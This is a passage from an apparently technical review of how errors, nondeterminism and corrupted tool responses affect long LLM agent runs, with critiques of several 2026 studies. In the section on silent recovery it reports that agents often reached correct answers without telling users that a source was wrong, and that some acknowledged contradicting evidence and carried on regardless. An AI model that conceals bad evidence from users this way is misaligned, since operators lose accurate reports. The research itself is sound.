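The linear limit holds whatever the agent does, because no score can exceed 1 and so $D(T)$ can't exceed $T$. Suppose an error doubled at every call, with scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on. After seven doublings, the score would reach its cap of 1, and the total would then grow by 1 per call. A plot of the total would look linear even though the error had grown exponentially before reaching the cap.

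The $\sqrt{T}$ part is a real result, but it is very loose for chains of this length. With $\beta$ = 0.7, $B$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 1, the 95% bound on total distortion after 10 calls is the average plus 33.5, even though the total can't exceed 10. If distortion averages 0.5 per call, the bound drops below the maximum possible total only after about 450 calls. Fan and colleagues drew a tighter curve for their experiments by using a less cautious estimate of how errors depend on one another. For Qwen2-7B, that curve reached 9.15 after 10 calls.

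The flat score per call is more informative, because compounding errors should have raised it. But the experiment made compounding unlikely. The tools returned fixed, stored answers, and the software that generated the queries built each one on earlier results only with probability $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.7. When they later estimated $\beta$ from the scores, they got 0.68 to 0.71.

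Harmless rewording can also change the score, because the software treats phrases such as "speed of light" as facts and may count a paraphrase as a mismatch. For a third model, Mistral-7B, the total over 30 calls was 27.06 when the score counted only facts and 5.07 when it counted only meaning. Corrupting the tool outputs, the test closest to an environment change, barely raised Mistral's total, from 15.89 with clean tools to 15.96 at the highest noise level. The corruption may have had little effect on the model, or the score may be poor at detecting damage because it was already at half its maximum with clean tools.

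The fading assumption leaves out errors whose effects persist, such as a mistaken payment. If an agent refunds the wrong customer at step 3, the money is still lost at step 60. This corresponds to $\beta$ = 1, where the bound no longer applies. The distortion score might not reflect the loss either, since the agent could describe the mistaken payment accurately in every later response.

### Returning to trusted sources

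Fan and colleagues advise agents to return periodically to an authoritative source, which they call re-grounding. Their suggested interval is the number of steps after which an error's influence falls below a threshold $\theta$:

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\theta}{\ln\beta} \right\rceil$$

For $\beta$ = 0.7 and a threshold of 5%, this gives nine steps. That number follows from those two choices, not from an experiment comparing intervals.

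Oddly, the formula also gives a longer interval between checks when errors last longer. With $\beta$ = 0.9, the recommended interval rises to 29 steps, so an agent following it would check its sources only after 95% of an error's influence had faded by itself. In the conference version of the same work, Fan and colleagues recommend more frequent checks as influence becomes more persistent, which makes more sense.

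Checking can help a lot when errors don't fade on their own. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, never recovers on its own, and does nothing irreversible. After 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of being off course. If a perfect check every nine steps puts it back on course, an error lasts five steps on average, and the agent is off course only about 5% of the time. For irreversible actions, the timing of a check matters more than its frequency. For example, an agent can prevent a wrong refund by rereading the policy and the order just before issuing it, but not by checking two steps later.

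The source also has to be independent of the disturbance. If the order tool has permanently changed its date format, a second lookup will return the same format, so it helps to check the emailed receipt instead.

### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different paths. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures how fast the paths separate. If the gap between them is $d_0$ at the start, then while it remains small, the gap after $t$ steps is roughly

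$$d_t \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

The gap grows if the exponent is positive and shrinks if it is negative. For example, one rule doubles a number and drops anything before the decimal point, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. If a second sequence starts at 0.300001, the gap of one millionth doubles at each step, so $\lambda$ = ln 2, or about 0.69. The gap is about 0.001 after 10 steps and about 0.5, half the available range, after 19.

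*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives the general rule that a gap of size $\delta$ reaches size 1 after about $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps, which is 20 here. Making the initial gap a thousand times smaller adds only ten steps. For the same reason, weather forecasts have a limited range however accurate the initial measurements are.

The models in which disturbances fade have negative exponents. In the recovery model, each step multiplies the effect of a disturbance by 0.79, which corresponds to $\lambda$ = −0.24. Fan and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.7 corresponds to −0.36. Measuring this exponent for text generation would show which sign is right for language models, but Farid notes that nobody has done so yet.

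Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, came closest. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, and set the temperature to zero so that it always picked the most probable token. They made a tiny random change, about 0.0004 in total size, to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without changing the prompt's wording. Then they compared the model's internal states as it wrote.

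In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first produced identical tokens. During this phase, the distance between their internal states could shrink, giving a negative exponent. Once a token differed, each run fed its own token back into its context, and the distance jumped until it could grow no further. An exponential curve generally fitted this pattern poorly, and Jaca and colleagues concluded that they couldn't reliably estimate a single exponent for the whole process. They recommend counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

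They also varied how many previous tokens the model could use. When it could use only the latest token, the runs never separated, but with very short windows they separated almost at once. With medium-sized windows, the runs never separated because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token, and both runs then had the same text in their windows. With long windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs eventually separated. An altered tool response could similarly have no lasting effect if it left an agent's context before affecting anything the agent wrote or did.

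### Why diverging text can lead to the same answer

Jaca and colleagues measured only path divergence. Their example prompts are for a review of interstellar propulsion and an essay on childhood and personality. Neither has a single right answer, so two essays can differ in almost every sentence and be equally good.

Even for single sentences, embedding distance is a poor guide to whether the content differs. Fan and colleagues compared "The meeting is on Monday at 3PM" with a rewording that stated the same facts, and the embedding distance was still 0.35.

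Tool calls can also bring diverging runs back together, because differently worded reasoning can lead to the same action. Essay writing has no comparable step. Two refund agents, for example, might reason in different words and then both request order 1182. The tool returns the same record to both, and the shop's database is in the same state. Their contexts still differ, but the differences may never affect the refund.

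A run can fail even if a disturbance fades, because it can be stable in a bad state. Farid studied small language models that had begun repeating a phrase. At each token, the chance of leaving the loop depends on how far the repeated token's score is ahead of its rivals' scores. With one rival, a temperature of 1 and a lead of 5 points, the chance is about 0.7%. Repetition tends to increase the lead until it levels off, and at 8 points the chance is 0.03%. Coding agents have a similar problem with repeated actions. When Lauffer and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter learner failed without submitting a fix, an AI judge classed 58% of those failures as stuck in a loop. A small disturbance to such a run would probably fade, and the run would still fail.

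After the refund agent reads "03/04/2026", its choice between "April" and "March" may depend on a single token. Two runs could match word for word up to that token, with a negative exponent throughout, and then reach opposite decisions.

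## Repeated runs with nothing changed

Two runs of the same task can diverge at a single token even when nobody has changed anything the agent reads. The same prompt often produces different runs even at a temperature of zero, which removes chance from the choice of tokens. These runs diverge because of differences in the last digits of numbers inside the model's calculations, a much smaller disturbance than an altered tool response.

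### Rounding errors on a shared server

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which many models run. BF16 has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer starts with 1 and adds 0.0016, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

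The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches. The software splits long sums into blocks, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the size of the batch. Batch size varies with the load on the server. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers this the main reason that nearly all hosted models give varying answers. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a refund agent's calculations.

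Those digits matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware set-up, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Yuan and colleagues also ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of math problems at temperature zero, under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In BF16, the text differed between set-ups on more than 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format, which rounds far less. The answers changed too, and on a set of 30 competition problems the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups.

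Most rounding differences don't change the output, because the top-ranked token still ranks first. The Signal, a newsletter, describes an experiment in which He and colleagues sent a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and by the end there were 80 different answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test with a smaller Qwen3 model, in which a prompt processed in a batch of 8 copies produced different text from token 58 onwards than the same prompt processed alone. Batches of 32 and 128 copies produced the same text as the prompt alone.

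Running a model on a private machine can remove the variation between identical runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on a single graphics card that handled one request at a time. At temperature zero, all 12 test cases gave the same answer 20 times in a row. When they added other traffic, 4 of the 12 gave more than one answer.

Agents also have sources of variation that a language model on its own lacks. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) list several, including retrieved documents, live databases, clocks and timeouts. Fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't stop a database from changing between runs. A control run therefore keeps constant only what the evaluator controls. If the order tool times out once during a control run, that run contains an unplanned perturbation.

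### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much these differences matter over whole agent runs. They gave the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified to three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two harnesses. Each model ran at its recommended temperature and at zero, ten times per setting, for 60,000 trajectories in all. To locate the split between two runs $i$ and $j$, they found the first token at which the two differ:

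$$\tau_{\text{div}}(i,j) = \min\{k : t^i_k \neq t^j_k\}$$

Here $t^i_k$ is the $k$-th token of run $i$, and the count includes tool responses as well as the model's own text. In one harness, the median pair of DeepSWE-preview runs diverged 5 tokens after the shared prompt at the recommended temperature and 56 tokens after it at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 9 and 32. At either temperature, the runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

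The usual measure of success on such benchmarks is pass@1, the chance that a single run solves a task, averaged over all tasks. Most evaluators estimate it from one run per task. Across the ten repeats of each setting, the gap between the highest and lowest of these estimates was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reliably narrow the gap. DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer problems at temperature zero (20.4%) than at its recommended temperature (31.4%), so an evaluator who uses zero to reduce noise may test a weaker agent.

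The average score can stay stable while many individual task results change between runs, because the gains and losses nearly cancel. For DeepSWE-preview in the second harness, the score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. If runs are independent, a standard deviation of that size over 500 tasks means that any two runs disagree on roughly a fifth of the tasks.

Two further measures show this disagreement directly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a task that the agent solved in $c$ of $m$ runs, one can estimate them as

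$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The binomial coefficients count the ways of picking $k$ runs. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. A task with 7 successes in 10 runs scores 21/252, or about 8%, on pass^5, because only 21 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no failure. It scores 100% on pass@5, because any five runs include at least one success. For $k = 1$, both formulas reduce to pass@1.

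| | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, second harness | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, first harness | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

The chance that five runs of a task include both a success and a failure, calculated as pass@5 minus pass^5, is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2. Otherwise, all five runs end the same way, even though repeated runs typically diverge within the first 1%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, five DeepSWE-preview runs would give mixed results on 87% of tasks. The actual figure is much lower, which means that the task itself determines many outcomes, whichever path the agent takes.

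One of the mixed tasks requires adding a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then guessed which file was the right one and searched only that file, while the second searched the whole directory. The first run's guess was correct, but it inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second run looked at more of the code and succeeded.

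The small difference in wording at token 94 may have cascaded into opposite outcomes, as Bjarnason and colleagues say. But the first run failed because of where it later chose to insert the code, and a run that started with "check" could have made the same mistake. One pair of runs can't show whether the wording changed the odds of failure.

They also argue that longer runs amplify variance, since every early difference affects everything after it, but they didn't test this by comparing the share of mixed results between short and long runs. A proper comparison would need to separate length from difficulty, because a very long, very hard task that always fails has no variance in its outcome.

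### Which differences go with failure

Almost any two coding trajectories differ when compared token by token. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared tool calls instead. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

One of Yagubyan's measures, tool-sequence similarity, compares the order of tool names. It is 1 minus the edit distance that Mazhar and colleagues used for event sequences, averaged over all pairs of runs. The other, argument consistency, is the share of argument names and values that two runs have in common at the same step. Sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but with different search terms, date formats and message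 texts.

Only differences in sequence were associated with failure. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task into halves at a sequence similarity of about 0.90. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time in the more consistent half and 61.2% in the less consistent half. Argument consistency had almost no correlation with correctness (0.12, which chance could easily produce).

Part of that contrast comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if it called every tool on a required list, so leaving one out both lowered sequence similarity and made the run wrong. The scoring checked only certain arguments, and only against loose patterns. Harder tasks can also lower both consistency and accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models, whose averages ranged from 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per task. Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks with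 at most two sequences and 41–65% on tasks with four or more, but the paper notes that task difficulty confounds this comparison. Among tasks of medium difficulty, all four models were still more accurate on those with fewer sequences, by 7 to 34 points, but this result is based on few tasks.

Tool-call arguments matter more when they affect something outside the conversation. A refund agent that enters order 1128 instead of 1182 calls the usual tools in the usual order but pays the wrong customer. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models five times on each of 50 clinical tasks, such as ordering a test or a referral. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, repeated runs placed orders on 43 tasks, and on 28 of those the runs differed in a medical code, a recorded value, a medication or a dose. The researchers also recorded how often the path and the pass-or-fail verdict changed between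 runs with the same setup.

| Model and temperature | Tasks whose paths differed | Tasks whose verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 28 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 49 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 35 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 50 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

Paths differed far more often than verdicts, as in the coding runs. But these models passed only 18–31% of runs, so when a task's verdict stayed the same across runs, it was usually a failure. Llama at 0.7 placed different orders across runs on 22 tasks without any change of verdict, and on nearly all of those it failed every run, each time in a different way.

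Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between tool sequences appeared in step one or two, and recommends monitoring those steps. But the tasks called for only one to four different tools, and even the hard ones took three calls on average. In a three-call run, steps one and two are two thirds of the places where a first difference could appear, so the 60% figure is not evidence that early steps are especially unstable. Tasks this short also can't show whether a difference at step two would have faded by step twenty.

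### When successes and failures separate

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied longer runs, using published trajectories from Toolathlon, a benchmark whose tasks take about 20 turns on average in applications such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets. The trajectories cover three runs of each of 108 tasks by each of 22 models. Of 2,286 complete model-task pairs, 65.0% failed all three runs, 12.5% passed all three, and the remaining 515 had mixed results. Comparing a model's successes and failures on the same task holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed.

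For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by the family of models under study. With $C$ for this set of usual tools and $T$ for the set of tools that a run has called, the run's adherence is

$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}$$

A score of 1 means the run called all the usual tools and no others. In one task, the agent had to collect data about code repositories and write it to a file. The usual tools were one that fetches JSON data, one that writes files and one that declares the job done. A successful run called just these three, in six steps, and scored 1. A failed run by the same model began with the same five calls, then fetched a web page instead of writing the file. It made 32 more calls to tools outside the usual set, never wrote the file and scored 0.11.

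Over whole runs, successes scored 0.060 higher than failures on average. The difference was modest, with the successful run closer to the usual set in about 60% of the mixed pairs. Lee then used a slightly smaller sample to examine when the gap appeared.

| Share of the run completed | Adherence of successes minus failures | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | No |
| 25% | +0.011 | No |
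| 50% | +0.012 | No |
| 75% | +0.015 | Barely |
| 100% | +0.039 | Yes |

The first tool call did not predict whether a run would succeed. Runs that opened with a different tool from the model's other attempts succeeded 51.3% of the time. Lee also found that an off-path call, meaning a call to a tool outside the usual set, raised the chance that the next call would be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. Lee concludes that runs fail through gradual, self-reinforcing drift rather than one early mistake.

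### Does drifting cause the failure?

The timing also fits the opposite direction of cause and effect. An agent that has misread a file may notice later that its numbers don't add up and then try one tool after another. In that case the misreading causes both the failure and the unusual calls. Lee argues for causation on the grounds that a model's runs of one task differ only by chance, and that chance doesn't depend on which runs will succeed. This rules out model ability and task difficulty as explanations, but chance could also have produced the misreading. Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could raise both its adherence and its chance of success.

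The adherence score at the end of a run also partly measures whether the run succeeded. In the repository task, the goal is to write the file, and the tool for doing so is one of the three usual tools. If the agent gives up before that step, the run scores lower on adherence because it failed. This may explain why more than half of the final gap opens in the last quarter of the run.

The table is weak evidence that early steps are harmless. The measure could miss a small early gap because it records only tool names. An agent that opens the wrong file with the right tool still gets a full score. Runs that have made only two or three calls have also had little chance to differ. The 95% interval at the halfway point runs from −0.002 to +0.026, so the gap there could be as large as two thirds of the final one. The estimate also barely changed between 50% and 75% of the run, from 0.012 to 0.015,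 although only the second is statistically significant.

Differences in run length also complicate the comparison. Halfway through each run of the repository task, the successful run had made 3 calls and the failed run 19. A call-by-call comparison would have clearly shown the split at the sixth call, about a sixth of the way into the failed run. The example looks more like a single mistake followed by a long attempt to recover than the gradual drift Lee uses it to illustrate.

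Off-path calls may also cluster for reasons other than one call causing the next. Some runs adopt an unusual but workable approach and call the same off-path tool many times. Without an adjustment for such differences between runs, the chance of an off-path call was about 9% after a usual tool and 51–59% after an off-path one. Lee's 22.7 points come from comparing calls within the same run, so differences between runs probably account for much of the raw clustering. This comparison doesn't adjust for phases within a run. If an agent has to read four web pages in a row, the first off-path call predicts the next three without causing them.

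Even if the whole 22.7 points were causal, the effect would fade quickly. In the recovery model, each step multiplied the effect of a disturbance by 0.79. Here the factor would be 0.227, so one off-path call would raise the chance of another by 23 points at the next call, 5 points at the one after that and 1 point at the third. Most departures seem to end quickly, but a few runs get stuck in a way this fading doesn't explain. The failed repository run made 33 off-path calls in a row. Even with a 59% chance of staying off the path at each call, a streak that long would occur about once in 20 million attempts.

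### Restarting suspect runs

If drift shows before a run fails, software could restart the run. Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-adherence third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs, but used a statistical model of how success varies with adherence and assumed that each new run would reach the adherence of the successful runs on the same task.

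A new run may drift as well. Across the 515 mixed pairs, the average success rate was 49.4%. If the suspect runs are spread evenly over those pairs, plain restarts would raise their success rate from 44.9% to about 49%, half the estimated gain. The estimate also covers only pairs with mixed results, and an operator can't know in advance which tasks those are. Most of Toolathlon's pairs failed every time, so many restarts would use another run only to fail again. Restarting also doesn't undo emails or payments the first run already sent.

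There is also a practical problem, because nobody knows when a run in progress is three quarters done. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, therefore tested predictions after a fixed number of turns. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. They compared only runs of the same task by the same model.

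In about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models, the predictor scored 0.52 after 2 turns, 0.54 after 5, 0.60 after 10 and 0.65 after 20. The later figures cover fewer runs because many had ended by then. In 67,000 runs by a larger Qwen coding model, the score stayed at about 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20. Reported scores for published predictors are 0.85 to 0.94, but they come from comparing runs across different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that giving every run its task's usual failure rate scores 0.945 on that test, without using any information from the run itself. Because all runs of a task get the same predicted failure rate, this method can help decide which tasks to attempt but not which runs to stop.

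They also replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to see how good a predictor would have to be for early stopping to help. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only once the predictor's within-task score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. They cite a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which restarts unpromising runs and cut token use by 14.6–20.4%, but saving tokens is easier than solving more tasks.

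In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) predicted outcomes much better on individual tasks. They turned each run's actions and tool responses into embeddings and trained a separate predictor for each task. These predictors scored up to 0.95 on runs they hadn't seen. They also trained a general model that needs only a few example runs of a new task and can make confident predictions long before a run ends. So runs contain signs of their outcome that tool names and turn counts miss. Recognizing those signs seems to require examples of the specific task succeeding and failing, which a company may have for a common task like refunds but not for a one-off request.

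### How early splits fit with late failures

The step where two runs first differ may not be the step that decides their results. Let $V_t$ be the chance that a run succeeds, given its first $t$ steps. Before the first step, $V_0$ is the agent's pass@1 on that task, and at the end of the run $V$ is 1 or 0. Two runs diverge as soon as their text differs, but their chances of success can differ only after $V$ changes in at least one of them. Different wording that leads to the same tool call probably leaves $V$ unchanged, whereas misreading 3 April as 4 March lowers it.

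Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each step carries a 3.4% risk of a fatal error, so that half of all runs succeed. Any two runs may differ in wording from the first sentence, but only 13% of the runs that eventually fail have made their fatal error by step 2, 32% by step 5 and 59% by step 10. Successes and failures would separate gradually even though the risk is constant and no error makes another more likely. The slow growth of Lee's gap is therefore not evidence that errors compound.

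A monitor would detect the separation even later, because an error that causes a run to fail can look like normal work. For example, a refund agent that misreads a date at step 2 might not make an unusual tool call, such as searching old emails, until the customer objects.

Tracking $V$ through a run requires restarting the run from saved points, as Canale and Soulis did for single actions. In the Django case, one could run 50 continuations from "Let me search" and 50 from "Let me check". If 30% of the first group and 70% of the second succeeded, the difference in wording at token 94 would have affected the chance of success. If both groups succeeded about half the time, the wording would have made little difference, and the failure would have come from the later step at which one agent put the code in the wrong place.

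## Experiments that alter one tool response

Restarting a run from a saved point can also show how much a single tool response matters. The experimenter makes two copies of a run up to the moment a tool responds, changes the response in one, and lets the agent continue in both.

### Copy, change and continue

In the refund example, the experimenter would copy the run just as the agent looks up the order. One copy receives the true purchase date, "2026-04-03", and the other receives "2026-03-04". Any later lookup returns the true date in both copies, so only one response is altered. The continuations with the true date are the controls. Subtracting their success rate from that of the continuations with the false date gives the effect, as in Canale and Soulis's test of replaced actions.

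Published experiments follow this design to varying degrees. Some branch from an exact copy of a run, while others start each run from the beginning and apply the change at a set point. They also differ in which runs they start from and whether they include unchanged controls. Either choice can affect the results more than the altered response does.

### Silent recovery

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the design to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The experiment started from runs that had reached the right answer. It replaced one tool response that the answer depended on, using six kinds of change, and then let the agent continue with unaltered tool responses. Three models produced 3,175 altered runs.

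Of the judged runs, 87.5% still reached the right answer. In about 63% of those (54.8% of all judged runs), the agent did not acknowledge that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but they usually didn't notice wrong facts in fluent text.

An agent could recover silently by finding and using the right fact from a later search, by knowing the answer from training, or by spotting the conflict without writing anything about it. In each case, the user gets a correct answer but no warning that one of the sources was bad. If the refund agent relies on the emailed receipt without saying so, the shop doesn't learn that its order tool returned a false date.

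The choice of model affected recovery most. GPT-4.1 recovered 94–98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 71–78%. The two models differed by at least 16 points, while each model's own rate varied by at most 7.

### What starting from successes does to the figure

Starting only from successful runs biases the 87.5% in two directions. One bias makes the altered responses look more harmful than they are, because some of the runs succeeded by luck. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and answers each of the other 40 correctly half the time. It will succeed on about 80 questions, 20 of them by luck. If it reruns those 80 with nothing changed, it will succeed on the 60 again but on only about 10 of the other 20, for a success rate of 87.5%. Continuing from partway through a successful run would usually go better than this, since some of the steps that led to success are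 already done. Still, the altered responses lowered success in this sample by at most 12.5 points, and possibly by much less.

The household experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows the same bias in real data. Giving the agent one extra, accurate observation lowered its success rate by 6.5 percentage points on the 93 tasks it had originally completed. The drop was only 3.8 points when the 13 tasks it had originally failed were included, because a few of those failures became successes.

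The filter also makes agents look more robust, because it favours questions they find easy. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents answer HotpotQA questions when the search tool returns no evidence. On F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 65.8 with working search and 52.7 without evidence, so it could answer many of the questions from memory. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 44.8 to 22.3. A strong model's recovery from a false search result may therefore depend little on the unaltered results that follow.

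Errors are also relatively easy to recover from in question answering. Searching Wikipedia doesn't change it, so the agent can repeat a search that went wrong, and only the final answer counts. Zhang and colleagues also kept the runs short, with at most eight steps, which leaves little time for an error to spread but also few chances for the agent to correct it.

They also ran a test without the success filter. On 300 questions, they made Qwen2.5-7B's first search return a wrong but related page and let every later search work normally. Its F1 fell from 44.8 to 39.1, and the share of exactly correct answers from 33.7% to 29.7%, a net loss of about one correct answer in eight. When every search returned such pages, F1 fell to 9.5, so most of that drop came from the false results after the first search.

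In another of their tests, however, corrupting only the first search result accounted for a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B when each run was counted as a success or a failure. GPT-4o withstood a single bad result much better. The results may differ between tests because the tests measured success differently, or because some false pages mislead more than others.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict failure from the first search alone. It had an AUROC of about 0.80 on runs where the search results were either all reliable or all false. On runs with one false result followed by accurate ones, it scored 0.52, close to guessing. A false first result does little to predict how a run will end if the agent can still find good evidence.

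Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19, they acknowledged the evidence and carried on regardless. The sample excluded successful runs, so these figures don't contradict the high recovery rate on HotpotQA.

### Visible errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared the effects of four kinds of fault, using unchanged runs as the baseline. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. Each altered run contained a single fault, usually around the third step. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a rejected parameter name) produced an error message. The fourth was a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20–60%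 or a list with an item removed.

Kraishan checked whether each run left the environment in the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model. Kraishan also used a language model to classify, from the agent's written output, whether the agent had treated the tool response as a problem.

| | Agent treated the response as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
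| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Two fault-free runs ended in different states 37% of the time (top row). With a wrong value, the figure was 40%, and chance could explain the difference of about 3 points. Only the missing tool had a clear effect. That fault may have been closer to a lasting change than to a single altered response, because Kraishan writes both that later calls behaved normally and that no retry could undo the loss.

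The small differences don't prove that the other faults were harmless, because the 95% interval for the fault-free figure runs from 53% to 73%, which is too wide to rule out an effect of several points. Checking only the final state also misses some harm. If a travel agent reads a wrong price and repeats it to the customer without booking anything, the environment is unchanged but the customer has false information.

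Agents noticed wrong values far less often than error messages. The gap is even wider after accounting for false alarms, which occurred in 26.8% of fault-free cases. An error message is explicit, but to catch a wrong value the agent has to compare it with something else, such as the size of a fuel tank or an earlier version of a list. *Tools Fail* (2024) had already found that models trusted a broken calculator too much when it gave wrong answers without an error message.

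Noticing a fault didn't guarantee recovery. Runs in which the agent treated the response as a problem ended in the fault-free state 55.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the rest. That comparison mixes faults that are easy to notice with faults that are easy to survive. Among runs with the same kind of fault, those in which the agent noticed it recovered more often, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan also limited the comparison to runs by the same model.

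Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups recovered about equally often. Telling agents to check every result did not help them notice wrong values, which they did 59.6% of the time with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B hedged more in runs that failed, so an agent can express doubt about a search result and still follow it.

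How strange a tool response looks is also a poor predictor of its effect on the agent. Xu and Pedersen (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured how unlikely a model found a faulty response and, separately, the probabilities it gave to the possible next actions. Some faults that the model found only slightly unlikely still shifted the agent towards state-changing actions. The refund case could work this way, since "2026-03-04" is as ordinary a date as "2026-04-03" but leads to a refusal.

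### Giving up a correct answer

A tool response can also talk a model out of something it had right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, compared the probability that models gave to the correct answer before and after using a tool. They describe the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If $\eta$ is the model's log-odds before the tool, $\nu$ is the log-odds that the tool evidence supports and $\lambda$ is the weight the model gives to that evidence, the new log-odds are

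$$\rho = (1-\lambda)\,\eta + \lambda\,\nu$$

Suppose a model is 95% sure of a correct answer, and a misleading tool response gives that answer only a 20% probability. If the model averages the log-odds of the two with equal weights, it ends up 69% sure and keeps its answer. If it gives the response a weight of 0.8 and its own belief 0.2, it ends up 37% sure and probably switches.

This predicts that tools do the most harm where the model has stronger grounds for the correct answer than the tool provides. In such cases, Qwen3-Coder-30B changed a correct answer to a wrong one 15.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% otherwise. Some of this is regression to the mean, because a model that starts very confident in the right answer has more room to fall than to rise. Zhao and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by shuffling the sizes of the updates between questions. Depending on how they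 shuffled, regression to the mean accounted for between 40% and two thirds of the cases where confidence fell from above 50% to below it.

A correct tool response can also lead the model to a wrong answer. In one question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85, the correct option combined the number 98,770 with an equivalent formula. The model gave this option a probability of 99%. Python then confirmed both parts, but the model switched to an option with only the number because that seemed more direct. In a manual check of 240 wrong answers after tool use, 15.0% came from misreading correct evidence in this way. The largest group, 34.6%, involved evidence that contradicted the model's final answer.

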